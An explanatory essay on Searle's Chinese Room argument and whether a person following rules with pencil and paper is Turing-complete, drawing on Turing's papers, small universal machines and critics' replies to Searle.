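# The Chinese Room argument and the person with pen and paper as a Turing-complete system

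## What do the Chinese Room argument and Turing completeness claim?

The Chinese Room is an argument in the philosophy of mind that a computer could not understand a language simply by running the right program. John Searle presented it in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) through a story about a man who answers questions in Chinese, a language he does not know, by following written rules. Turing completeness is a concept from the theory of computation. Roughly, a system is Turing-complete if it could carry out any computer program, given enough time and storage. The two ideas are connected because the man in the story does a computer's job by hand.

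Searle was an American philosopher at Berkeley. The journal that published his article printed 27 commentaries with it, most of which tried to find a mistake in the argument, and such attempts continued for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Pat Hayes had by 1991 defined cognitive science as the ongoing project of refuting Searle.

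### The story of the room

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese and doubts he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which shapes. He understands the rules as well as any English speaker would. But he identifies the Chinese symbols by their shapes alone, which is all he means by calling them "formal".

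Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story" and the third "questions". They call what he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

Searle then adds a comparison that his later short summaries leave out. The same people also pass in stories and questions in English, and he answers those too. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. To people outside, his English answers are equally good, because he is a native English speaker. But he understands the English stories, while he answers the Chinese questions only by matching shapes.

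Searle did not have to define understanding, because he could compare the man's handling of Chinese with his handling of English, which the man plainly understood. Searle agreed with critics that understanding comes in kinds and degrees. He could follow stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. His argument needed only one clear case of not understanding.

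### Schank's story programs and strong AI

Searle modeled the three batches on the work of Roger Schank, a researcher at Yale whose group wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* defines a script as a fixed chain of actions that describes how a familiar situation normally goes. His restaurant script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, exiting) and parts for a customer, a waitress, a chef and a cashier. Each action makes the next one possible. Stories leave out most of these actions, and the program fills them in from the script.

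Wendy Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* describes a 1975 session in which the Yale group's program SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) produced answers to questions about a story. In the story, a hostess seats John and gives him a menu. He orders lobster, is served quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. SAM's answers were that John ate lobster, that he "probably" enjoyed it, and that he paid the bill. The story mentions neither the eating nor the paying.

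To answer many why-questions, SAM found the act in a fixed chart of the goals that make up a restaurant visit and reported the next goal. In the chart, getting a menu leads to ordering, so SAM answered that the hostess gave John a menu so that he could order. Paying leads to leaving, so it answered that John paid so that he could leave. A clerk with the chart on paper could do the same lookup without knowing what a restaurant is.

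Searle gives two stories about a man who orders a hamburger. In the first, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader asked whether he ate it would say no, without being told. In the second, he is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, and a reader would say he ate it. Schank's programs could answer questions of this sort, and Searle wanted to know what follows from that.

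"Strong AI" is Searle's name for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. For Schank's program, this would mean that the machine understands the story and that the program explains how people understand stories. "Weak AI" is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses exactly and testing them. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

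Searle used Schank's work mainly as an example, and said in a note that Schank himself was not necessarily committed to the strong view. He did name Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, as having written that computers understand in exactly the sense that people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Schank's 1978 explanation that by "understand" he meant that the program builds a linked causal chain representing the events of the story. By 2015 Schank was denying that any computer understands what someone tells it.

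Searle also did not think the details of the example mattered. He wrote that the same argument would apply to SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about toy blocks, and to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early conversation program. He then extended it to "any Turing-machine simulation of human mental phenomena", which turned his objection to some restaurant programs into a claim about every program anyone could write.

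Searle later adapted the story to chess. Reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books in 1999, he described a "Chess Room", where a man who does not know chess looks up meaningless symbols in a book, passes other symbols out, and wins games.

### The argument in three steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces the core of the argument to three steps. In slightly different words they are:

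1. If strong AI is true, then there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

If the first two steps are true, the third must be too. Step 1 is about *any* computing system, so a single counterexample refutes it, and step 2 offers one. The word "thereby" also matters, because a native Chinese speaker running the program in the room would understand every question, but not as a result of running it.

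The disputes are therefore about the first two steps. Step 2 depends on what Searle finds obvious when he imagines himself in the room, and on the assumption that a person could run the program. Step 1 attributes the understanding to the *system* that runs the program, and it is debatable whether the man is that system or only part of it.

Searle's argument is weaker against the second claim of strong AI, that the program explains human understanding. If the man can run the program and understand nothing, then the program is not sufficient for understanding. It might still be necessary, or be part of what happens in a person who does understand. Searle says nobody has given a reason to believe this, but he admits he has not shown it to be false.

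Searle's argument denies that something could think *solely* because it runs the right program. People often take it to mean that no machine can think, but Searle rejected that. In a series of questions and answers at the end of the 1980 article, he said that people are machines that can think, and that an artificial machine could think too if its makers duplicated the causes of thought, perhaps with a chemistry unlike ours. He also said that a digital computer could think, but only in a trivial sense, since he thought a brain can also be described as running programs.

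Ten years later, Searle was still correcting the misreading. In a letter to The New York Review of Books answering a March 1990 review, he denied ever holding that only neurons can produce a mind. He wrote that an aeroplane does not need feathers to fly, but it does need the power to overcome gravity, as birds do. Similarly, a thinking machine would need causal powers at least equal to those of a brain, and he did not believe that a program could supply them. He could not say what those powers are, and he called the processes in the brain "largely unknown".

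### Meaning, aboutness and what a mind is made of

*Syntax* is the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and *semantics* is what the symbols mean. The man in the room has the syntax, because he can tell one Chinese character from another and knows which one to send out next, but he does not know that one of them means "hamburger". Searle's general principle that syntax alone can never yield semantics goes further than the three-step argument and needs its own defence.

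*Intentionality* is the technical word for being about something, and has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A wish for chocolate, for example, is about chocolate. Searle counts beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states, but not anxiety that has no object. In the article's abstract, he concludes that a person could run the program and still lack the relevant intentionality. The man has thoughts about squiggles and rules, but none about the hamburger in the story.

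Searle's argument threatens *functionalism* more than any other theory of mind. Functionalists hold that what makes something a pain or a belief is its role in a system, meaning its causes and effects, and not the material it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doorstop, which can be a brick or a wooden wedge because what makes it a doorstop is what it does. Many functionalists add that a mental state's role is a role in a computation. If they are right, then anything that runs the right computation has the mental state, and that would seem to include an English speaker with a rule book.

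### Understanding and consciousness

The 1980 Chinese Room argument is about understanding, which here means knowing what the words mean. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing a colour. The two usually go together in people, but it is not obvious that they must. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog but understand no language.

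Searle's 1980 article mentions consciousness only in passing, but the topic later became central. The conclusion in the 1990 letter covers mental contents "conscious or otherwise". In the 1999 review for The New York Review of Books, Searle used the Chinese Room to argue against Kurzweil's forecast of conscious machines, though he conceded that he could not prove that a computer, or his chair, was not conscious. In 2014, after another review, he told the philosopher Luciano Floridi in the same publication that all information depends on conscious minds.

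Searle connects understanding to consciousness through the view that a state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. Even if he is right, the original story does not establish his later conclusion about consciousness. If understanding requires consciousness, a thing that lacks understanding may still be conscious. The man in the room is also an awkward test case because he is conscious the whole time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise finds that the 1980 argument does not directly support the shift from understanding to consciousness.

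Popular accounts tend to follow Searle's later work or claim more than he did. He died on 17 September 2025 (Kuhn, 2025, *John Searle (1932-2025)*). Semafor's obituary notice, *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025), summarized the thought experiment as an argument that AI could never be conscious, although Searle had said in 1990 that it did not show this.

### Turing machines and Turing completeness

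A *Turing machine*, named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. The tape is divided into squares, and the machine looks at one square at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next.

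A very simple example is a machine that starts at the left end of a row of strokes on a tape. Its table has two lines: on a stroke, move one square right; on a blank, write a stroke and stop. If it starts on three strokes, it ends with four. Someone who reads the strokes as numbers will say that the machine adds one, but the table contains nothing about numbers, and a person could follow both lines without thinking of arithmetic.

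A *universal machine* is a Turing machine that can simulate any other Turing machine when its tape holds a description of that machine. One fixed table of rules is therefore enough to run every program, just as one laptop can run software its makers never thought of. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can simulate any Turing machine, given enough time and storage. Turing completeness concerns only which calculations are possible, not how long they would take or what the symbols mean.

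The *Church–Turing thesis* is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever can be calculated by following a definite step-by-step rule. In The New York Review of Books, Searle criticized Kurzweil for stretching this to cover every problem that a human being can solve. The correction matters because the two sides disagree about whether everything a mind does consists of following such rules. Searle's own version was also slightly imprecise. He described the machine as using only zeros and ones, which are enough, but a Turing machine can use any finite set of symbols. He also called the thesis a mathematical result, though the notion of a "definite step-by-step rule" is too informal for a strict proof.

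Kurzweil pointed out that some machines work as neural nets, networks of simple processors loosely modelled on the brain, and do not manipulate symbols in the traditional way. Searle answered that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural net can. If so, a person with a rule book can too, and the Chinese Room argument still applies when the computer's design changes.

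Searle noted that when Turing began his work, a "computer" was a person who computes. Turing later called a person carrying out a program by hand a "paper machine", and Searle's room is one. His argument requires a very capable machine, since he says that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. Can a person with pencil and paper run any program? If so, does that person's ignorance of Chinese settle whether anything in the room understands it?

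## Is a person with pen and paper Turing-complete?

Searle assumed that a person could carry out any program by hand. He had good reason to, because Turing had modelled his abstract machines on people calculating on paper. *On Computable Numbers* (1936) breaks that work down into steps simple enough for a machine. Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004) reprints the article with a guide for modern readers.

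### What a person does when calculating

In section 9 of the article, Turing tried to show that his machines could calculate everything a person could calculate by following rules. He admitted that his arguments for this were bound to be "appeals to intuition" and so not fully satisfactory as mathematics.

Turing starts with the paper. Children do sums on squared paper and use the whole page, but they could do the same sums less conveniently on a single row of squares, so he replaces the page with a tape. He then puts some limits on the person.

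The person can use only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart. This limit barely restricts the person, because anyone can string a few symbols together to make more, as people write every whole number with ten digits. Turing remarks in passing that Chinese "attempts to have an enumerable infinity of symbols". The person in Searle's room could still handle Chinese, because any batch of Chinese writing contains a finite number of different characters, and a clerk could replace each of them with a number.

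The person can also see only a limited number of squares at once. Turing calls this limit B and does not specify its size. Nobody can tell at a glance whether two long rows of nines have the same number of digits, so a person who wants to take in more than B squares has to look several times. For the same reason, the person can shift attention only a limited distance in one step. Turing considers the objection that people can jump straight to a distant place if it has a label, as readers of a mathematical paper jump back to a numbered theorem. He replies that this works for a short number such as Theorem 12, but recognizing Theorem 157767733443477 would take several steps, because the reader would have to compare the number cited with the number on the theorem figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil.

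Finally, the person has only finitely many "states of mind". A state of mind here is whatever the person is keeping track of at that moment, such as having a one to carry. Turing limits the states for the same reason he limits the symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them.

On this account, the person's state of mind and the symbols in view together determine what happens next. In a single step, the person either changes one symbol or looks at a different square, and may also enter a new state of mind. This is very close to a Turing machine. The remaining difference is that the person sees B squares at once and the machine reads only one, but the machine can use its state to keep track of what it has just read.

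The limit on states of mind is the easiest part to doubt. Dresner, in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, finds Turing's quick argument for it "not very convincing" and quotes a better one from the logician Stephen Kleene. Kleene imagines a character called Smarty Pants, who claims he can calculate something by fixed rules but can't tell anyone the rules, because they cover the infinitely many states of his ever-expanding mind. Kleene rejects the claim because a method that can't be stated isn't a definite method in the sense that matters. His argument fits the Chinese Room well, since Searle's rules have to come from somebody else and must therefore be finite.

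Turing also described a way to avoid talking about states of mind. A person can stop a calculation, forget all about it and resume later, provided that he leaves himself a note explaining how to go on. Turing then imagined someone who does this after every step. He reads the note, carries out one step, writes the next note and leaves. The note replaces the state of mind, so everything needed to continue the calculation is on paper. Turing described one person, but a different person could carry out each step, since nobody has to remember anything between steps.

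### From people to machines and back

The 1936 argument shows that a Turing machine can do whatever a rule-following person can do. Calling the person Turing-complete requires the reverse, that a person can do whatever a Turing machine can do. This is much easier to accept, because following a machine's table only involves looking at a square, finding the matching line, writing a symbol, moving along the tape and remembering which state comes next.

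The reverse claim is also close to being true by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists four conditions for an "effective" method, the technical term for a definite step-by-step rule. The method must consist of finitely many exact instructions, and it must give the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error. A human being must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, using only paper and pencil, and it must not demand any insight or ingenuity.

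Turing stated the reverse claim in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London. He introduced the term "paper machine" there and wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, "subject to strict discipline", is "in effect a universal machine".

Turing designed his machines to imitate people calculating, and later said that people can imitate the machines. These are different claims, each with its own support, though together they can look circular. Dresner reads the later claim as a change of direction. In 1936 Turing started from human calculation and designed a machine to match it. By 1948, after his wartime work on real machines, he started from the machine, and it was worth pointing out that a person could do the same job.

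### A calculation by hand

A person can use the following table to add one to a number in binary, the notation that uses only the digits 0 and 1. The person starts at the rightmost digit, in the state "carry".

| State | Symbol in view | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | one square left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | stay | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | stay | stop |

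Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary.

1. The person sees a 1, writes 0 and moves left. The tape now holds 1010.
2. The person sees a 1, writes 0 and moves left. The tape now holds 1000.
3. The person sees a 0, writes 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

The third line of the table is for numbers such as 111, where the person runs out of digits while still carrying and has to write a new 1 in front, giving 1000.

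If K replaces every 1 and V replaces every 0, the person changes K to V and moves left, and on reaching a V or a blank, writes K and stops. The same three steps turn KVKK into KKVV. A person given only this version of the table could follow it perfectly but would have no way to tell that it was arithmetic.

Even someone who guessed that the person was doing arithmetic might guess the wrong operation. If K stands for 0 and V for 1, the person has turned 0100 into 0011, which is four into three, and the table subtracts one from any number above zero. The person makes the same marks in the same order under either reading.

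### One table for every program

Each calculation needs its own table, and a program that answers questions in Chinese would need an enormous one. But a person who has learned a universal machine's table never has to learn the Chinese program's table, because somebody can write it on the tape as data.

In Turing's code, D, DC and DCC stand for a blank, a 0 and a 1, and DA, DAA and so on stand for states. L means "move left" and N means "don't move". If DA is "carry", the first line of the increment table becomes DADCCDCLDA. Broken up, this is DA (in the state "carry"), DCC (on a 1), DC (write 0), L (move left), DA (stay in "carry"). With DAA for "stop", the whole table is:

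;DADCCDCLDA;DADCDCCNDAA;DADDCCNDAA

Someone writes this string on the tape, followed by the number 1011 and a record of the current state and position. The person in charge of the tape has a universal machine's table, which contains nothing about adding one. In outline, it tells the person to do the following:

1. Compare the current state and symbol with the start of each rule on the tape, letter by letter, ticking letters off in pencil, until one rule matches.
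2. Copy that rule's new symbol into the right place.
3. Move the position mark as the rule directs, and write down the new state.
4. Start again.

The person with the universal table is the *host machine*, which does the simulating. The increment machine is the *simulated machine*, whose steps the host reproduces. To switch from adding to chess or Chinese, somebody only has to change the string on the tape.

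The table for a universal machine can be surprisingly short. The mathematician Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal machine could be. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) recounts that Marvin Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe had a running competition in the early 1960s to find the smallest. Minsky published one with seven states and four symbols in 1962.

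Rogozhin's *Small universal Turing machines* (1996) presented several more, including one with four states and six symbols. It uses only 22 of the 24 possible combinations of state and symbol, so its table has 22 lines, the fewest known at the time. Woods and Neary's *Yurii Rogozhin’s Contributions to the Field of Small Universal Turing Machines* (2015) confirms the count and reports that by then one other machine, with five states and five symbols, had equalled it and none had beaten it.

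The 22 lines would fit on a postcard. The person would need to remember only which of the four states was current, or could keep track by putting a finger on the right part of the card. All the complexity of the simulated program would be on the tape.

Rogozhin's machines are so small because they simulate *tag systems*, which are simpler than Turing machines, rather than simulating other Turing machines directly. In the kind he used, the person looks at the first letter of a word, adds a fixed string for that letter to the end of the word, and deletes the first two letters. In one of Rogozhin's examples, with the letters changed, the person adds BAC for A, adds A for B, and stops at C. Starting from BAA, the person gets AA, then BAC, then CA, and stops because the word begins with C. Minsky had proved that a tag system of this kind can be universal. One of Rogozhin's machines therefore only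 has to find the rule for the first letter, copy its string to the end, and prepare the tape for the next round.

Using a small table makes the work longer. The original method for simulating a Turing machine with a tag system was exponentially slow, so the work multiplied with each extra step of the simulated machine. For decades it seemed that a tiny table might always require this much work. Neary and Woods report a much faster method, in which the work grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of simulated steps for the smallest machines of Rogozhin's type, and only as the square for some slightly larger machines. A sensible person would still choose a larger table. The small ones matter mainly because they show how little the person has to know.

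Which universal machine is the smallest also depends on the definition of a universal machine. Neary and Woods insist that nobody can claim to have the smallest without first giving an exact definition. According to Rogozhin, Minsky's machine damaged its own output. Other machines are smaller than Rogozhin's because they start on a tape that already has a pattern repeated forever on one or both sides of the input.

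An extreme case is Rule 110, which a person could run on squared paper by filling in one row after another. A square in the new row is black if the square above it or that square's right-hand neighbour is black, unless the square above and both its neighbours are all black. This rule is universal, provided that the first row has suitable patterns repeating endlessly on both sides. Someone who can tell black squares from white ones can therefore, in this looser sense, carry out any computation.

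### The person without the paper

Turing's phrase "in effect a universal machine" applied to a man *with* paper, pencil and rubber. Without them, the person can do much less.

Suppose a person hears a sequence of opening and closing brackets, read out one at a time, and must then say whether they all pair off, as they do in (()()) but not in ((). The brackets can be nested to any depth, and the person is not allowed to write anything down.

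First suppose that a person has only three states of mind. He may have heard zero, one, two or three opening brackets, so at least two of these four possibilities must leave him in the same state. Say that one and three opening brackets do. The reader then reads out one closing bracket. The right answer is yes if there was one opening bracket and no if there were three. But the person was in the same state and heard the same thing next in both cases, so he gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

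The argument works for any fixed number of states. A person with a million states of mind will make a mistake on some row that begins with at most a million opening brackets. A machine with a fixed number of states and no other storage is called a *finite automaton*, and a person who follows rules without paper behaves like one.

In practice, people would do quite well at this task, because they could count silently, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. It becomes much harder with two kinds of bracket, round and square, because the person then has to remember the order in which the brackets were opened. There are 1,048,576 ways to open 20 brackets of two kinds, and each needs a different series of closing brackets.

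The task is easy again with pencil and eraser. The person writes down each opening bracket, and rubs out the last one when a closing bracket of the same kind arrives. If the kinds don't match, or there is nothing left to rub out, the answer is no. If the paper is empty at the end, the answer is yes. The person needs only a few states of mind, however deep the nesting goes, because the unclosed brackets are written on the paper.

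This claim covers only people who are following rules with a limited memory, so it doesn't require a theory of the whole human mind. Turing justified his definitions by the fact that human memory is "necessarily limited". Dresner points out that this remark makes sense only if the person's memory corresponds to the machine's finite set of states, since the tape has no limit. So in 1936 the tape stood for paper, which is outside the person. By 1950, Turing was comparing a computer's store to the human calculator's paper, and also to his memory if he did some of the work in his head. People now usually call the tape the machine's memory, which makes it easy to forget that the unlimited part was outside the person.

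A person who memorised the program and did all the work mentally, as Searle proposes in reply to some of his critics, would still have finite memory.

### Limits of paper, time and accuracy

A fixed supply of paper isn't enough either. A sheet with 1,000 squares, each holding one of two symbols, has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible patterns. That number is vast but finite, so the person and the sheet together are a very large finite automaton, which will also fail at some depth of nesting.

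The person needs only a finite amount of paper at any one time. A calculation that ends has a finite number of steps, and each step reaches at most one new square, so it is enough to add another sheet whenever the last one is full. "Unlimited tape" means storage that can keep growing for as long as the calculation requires.

No real person has such a supply, and neither does any real computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 128 billion places that can each hold a 0 or a 1, so it too is a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states. As Copeland notes, Turing's machines can do calculations that no actual computer could do, because they are abstract and have unlimited memory. People still call ordinary computers Turing-complete, ignoring the limit on their memory. It would be unfair not to treat the person the same way.

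Turing completeness sets no time limit, so the person's slowness is no objection here, though it may matter to the story of the room. Someone who carried out one step per second, eight hours a day, every day for 50 years, would complete about 526 million steps. An ordinary processor, which performs billions of simple steps per second, needs less than a second for that. Death is not a special obstacle either, because the person can leave one of Turing's notes for a successor to continue from. Electronic computers also wear out, and their owners copy the data to new ones.

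A person also makes mistakes. If they get one step in 10,000 wrong, at random, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is about 37 percent, and the chance of completing 100,000 is about one in 22,000. A single wrong symbol can spoil everything that comes after it, so an unaided person would be very unreliable at long calculations.

People can reduce their errors by checking their work. Suppose that two people carry out every step separately and compare results before going on. If their mistakes are independent, both will go wrong on the same step only about once in 100 million steps, and they will usually notice even then because their wrong answers will differ. Checking can reduce errors to almost any level, though this takes more labour. Computer engineers similarly store extra digits to detect and correct errors in memory chips. Electronic parts are far more reliable than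 people, but they also fail, and the definition of a Turing machine leaves out both kinds of failure.

Turing's "strict discipline" requires the person to look up the right line every time, copy it correctly, and keep going without getting bored or taking a short cut. He must also not try to improve on the rules. If someone in Searle's room recognised a Chinese character and changed an answer because of it, he would no longer be running the program. The discipline keeps the person's own opinions and knowledge from affecting the result. A computer has no opinions to suppress, so this part of the idealisation applies only to people. The rest (endless storage, endless time and no errors) applies to every physical machine called Turing-complete.

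A person with pencil and paper is Turing-complete in the same ordinary sense as a laptop. The person and the expandable storage have this property together, and neither has it alone. The same is true of a computer, whose processor is a finite automaton without its memory.

### Turing's paper chess machine

In *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing wrote that one could make paper machines that played chess, and that playing against one gave "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive".

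Turing ended the report with a small experiment involving three men, A, B and C. A and C are rather poor chess players, and B operates the paper machine. The men use two rooms and pass moves between them. C plays a game against either A or the paper machine, without knowing which. Turing predicted that C might find it quite difficult to tell which one he was playing.

Turing ended the report by adding in brackets that this was "a rather idealized version of an experiment I have actually done". He didn't explain what he had idealised or who had played, and he gave no results. The remark is good evidence that he tried something like this with a real person and real rules, but no evidence that anyone mistook the paper machine for a human player.

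Łupkowski (2019), in *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*, argues that the experiment was a prototype of the Turing test, Turing's later proposal that a machine should try to pass for a human in typed conversation. In both, a judge must decide whether an unseen opponent is a person. Both also exclude experts as judges. A strong chess player would probably have spotted the paper machine quickly. Łupkowski admits that the chess experiment's influence on the later test is speculative, since Turing never wrote that it had any.

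Turochamp, a chess program that Turing designed in 1948 with the economist David Champernowne, is better documented. Turing worked through it with pen and paper, and Łupkowski cites an estimate by Frederic Friedel and the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov that each move took about half an hour. The record of a game Turing played this way against a colleague called Glennie survives. Kasparov described the moves in a 29-move game as legitimate and even "decent". At half an hour per move, a game of that length would take more than 14 hours of calculation. In the early 1950s, Turing started to write a version for the Ferranti Mark I computer at Manchester, but he never finished it.

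Turing's B also differs from the person in Searle's room in that he understands what his rules are about. Turing advised that B be both a mathematician and a chess player, so that he could work the paper machine fairly fast. A chess player can see at once where a knight may go, while someone who had never seen a chessboard would have to look it up each time in a longer set of rules. B's knowledge saves time but must not affect the choice of moves, so he has to play the move he has calculated even when he sees a better one.

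## Does the person's ability to simulate any computer help Searle or his critics?

Searle and his critics both rely on the fact that a person with pencil and paper can simulate any Turing machine. Searle uses it to extend his argument to every possible program. Some critics point out that people with paper understand English, so a Turing-complete system can understand. Others argue that the room can perform any computation that a Chinese speaker's brain performs, so it lacks nothing needed for understanding.

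### Searle's argument about every program

With the role of Turing completeness spelled out, Searle's argument runs as follows:

1. A person with pencil and paper can run any program that a digital computer can run.
2. Whichever program the person runs, he does not come to understand Chinese as a result.
3. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that ran it would understand Chinese as a result.
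4. Therefore no program is such that running it is enough for understanding Chinese.

The first premise supplies the word "any". Suppose the person could only carry out simple programs like SAM, the Yale story program. The story would then show, at most, that programs like SAM do not understand. A supporter of strong AI could agree, and predict that a better program, with steps no person could carry out, would do so. But a digital computer's program has no such steps. A more sophisticated program puts a longer string on the tape and takes more time and paper, but the person needs no new abilities. (Whether the room has everything that this requires is a separate question.)

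Searle made the same point in 1999, in a remark quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". A computer's speed and accuracy do not let it compute anything that the man could not compute in principle.

Searle needs the man to run the *same program* as the computer, not just produce the same answers by another method. He wrote that his point was not simply that two machines can match in input and output while working on different principles. A person could also follow whatever formal principles turn out to be the right ones. A universal machine suits Searle's purpose because it goes through the simulated machine's steps one by one.

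The third premise lets Searle draw a conclusion about all machines from a single case. Stevan Harnad explains in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) why supporters of strong AI have to accept this premise. He edited the journal that published Searle's article and had planned to refute the argument himself, until Searle told him that they agreed on the essential point.

Harnad restates strong AI as the view, which many researchers actually held, that mental states are computational states and that computational states are *implementation-independent*. A program needs a physical machine to run on, but its computational state doesn't depend on what the machine is made of or how it is built. A silicon chip and a clerk with a pencil can be in the same computational state. If understanding Chinese is such a state, then either everything that runs the program understands Chinese or nothing does,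 so a single system that runs the program without understanding Chinese would refute the view.

Normally, nobody can look into another mind to check whether it understands anything. Harnad describes an exception, which he calls Searle's periscope. If understanding is a computational state, a person can get into that state by running the program and then check whether he understands.

Harnad admits that this argument works only if understanding is conscious, because otherwise the person might understand Chinese without noticing. People can sometimes dial a phone number they cannot recall. Harnad accepts this as unconscious knowledge, but he does not think the idea applies to someone who exchanges letters in Chinese for a lifetime without ever knowing what they mean.

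### What critics concede if they blame the room

Harnad argues that critics have accepted Searle's conclusion without realising it when they say that the room is too crude to have a mind and that a proper computer would do better.

A critic might say that the room lacks some piece of equipment. If that equipment affects which computations are possible, as erasable storage does, Searle can add it. Once the person has enough paper and an eraser, Turing completeness guarantees that no other equipment of this sort is missing. If the equipment does not affect which computations are possible, as with electronic circuits, the critic is saying that understanding depends on something besides the program, which is what Searle was trying to prove. So anyone who thinks that the room could not have a mind, whatever program it ran, must also accept that no digital computer could have one just by running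 a program.

Searle made a similar point about a suggestion from Yale that the computer should control a robot with a camera and limbs. He replied that the suggestion adds causal connections with the outside world, so its proponents tacitly concede that thinking is not only manipulating symbols.

Critics who make this concession can still hold that a computer with the right circuits or the right body would understand Chinese, as long as they do not attribute that understanding to the program alone. Harnad thinks Searle claimed too much, because the argument shows only that thinking cannot be *all* computation, and computation could still be a large part of it.

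Other critics concede nothing, because they think the person and the paper together run the program and together understand Chinese. Turing completeness cannot settle this disagreement about what, if anything, understands it, because it concerns only what the person and the paper can compute.

Universality even makes the man's experience weaker evidence about whether a program understands Chinese. If he works from a universal machine's table, he follows the same few rules whether the tape holds a chess program or a Chinese one. This makes it easy to believe that he will not learn Chinese, but it also means that he could not tell from his own work whether the program on the tape understands it.

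### The objection that people with paper understand English

The simplest argument against Searle starts from the person's own abilities:

1. A person with pencil and paper is a Turing-complete system.
2. A person with pencil and paper understands English.
3. Therefore some Turing-complete systems understand a language.

Strictly, the person understands English, while the person and the paper together are Turing-complete. The objection therefore relies on the assumption that a system understands whatever one of its parts understands. Even with that assumption, it shows only that a system can be Turing-complete and also understand English. It doesn't show that computation produces understanding, just as the fact that the person has a liver doesn't show that computation produces livers.

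Searle allowed that a machine could manipulate zeroes and ones and "also be thinking for some other reason". In 1980 he denied that running a program was what made him understand English. To refute him, a critic would have to show that people understand English *because* they run a program, which is the point in dispute.

The objection does refute a cruder claim, which Searle did not make, that nothing Turing-complete could ever understand anything.

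It is hard to believe that Turing completeness alone is enough for understanding, because very simple things have it. Rule 110, given a suitable first row, is one example. Searle mentions that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. A new laptop with no language software is also Turing-complete in the ordinary sense, but it cannot answer questions about a restaurant.

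Supporters of strong AI believe that a system understands when it *runs* the right program. Turing completeness only means that a system *could* run it, so they don't have to say that a computer made of toilet paper and stones understands just because it is Turing-complete. It is a problem for strong AI only when someone imagines it running the program for Chinese. Searle thinks it obvious that paper and stones would understand nothing even then, but his opponents do not have to agree.

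No one has shown that understanding requires Turing completeness, either. A Chinese speaker who never learned to write has a limited memory and no paper to extend it, but still understands spoken Chinese. Most English speakers understand English even though they lose track of a sentence like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", which nests one clause inside another.

Even some theories that treat the brain as a computer do not make it Turing-complete. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) discusses Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's 1943 theory, in which the brain is a network of very simple model neurons. These networks need an added tape to compute everything a Turing machine can.

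Handling nested clauses does not require a Turing machine, even if the rules of a language allow clauses to nest without limit and speakers fail on long sentences only because they run out of memory. The person who checked brackets in pencil only ever added a bracket at the end or rubbed out the last one. A machine with only that kind of storage is weaker than a Turing machine, however much paper it has. Understanding may still depend on some ability that only Turing-complete systems have, but nobody has identified one.

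### The objection that the room can do a speaker's mental work

A more serious argument starts from the Chinese speaker instead of the man in the room:

1. The mental work that a Chinese speaker does to answer questions is computable, meaning that some Turing machine could do it.
2. A person with pencil and paper can simulate any Turing machine.
3. Therefore a person with pencil and paper can reproduce the speaker's mental work.
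4. Therefore the room need not lack anything computational that the speaker has.

*Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) presents similar reasoning as one of the earliest and deepest grounds for optimism about artificial intelligence. Nobody knew what function would produce a conscious person's responses, but Church's and Turing's results seemed to guarantee that a machine with the right program could compute it and so pass the Turing test.

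Even if all four steps are correct, they do not settle whether the room understands Chinese, because none of them defines understanding. A functionalist who holds that understanding Chinese consists in doing the right computation can conclude that the room understands. Searle starts from the premise that the room plainly does not understand, and can conclude that understanding is more than computation. Both conclusions follow from their premises, and Turing completeness supports them equally.

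The argument shows that it is inconsistent to compromise by saying that the speaker understands Chinese purely by computing, while the room does exactly the same computation without understanding.

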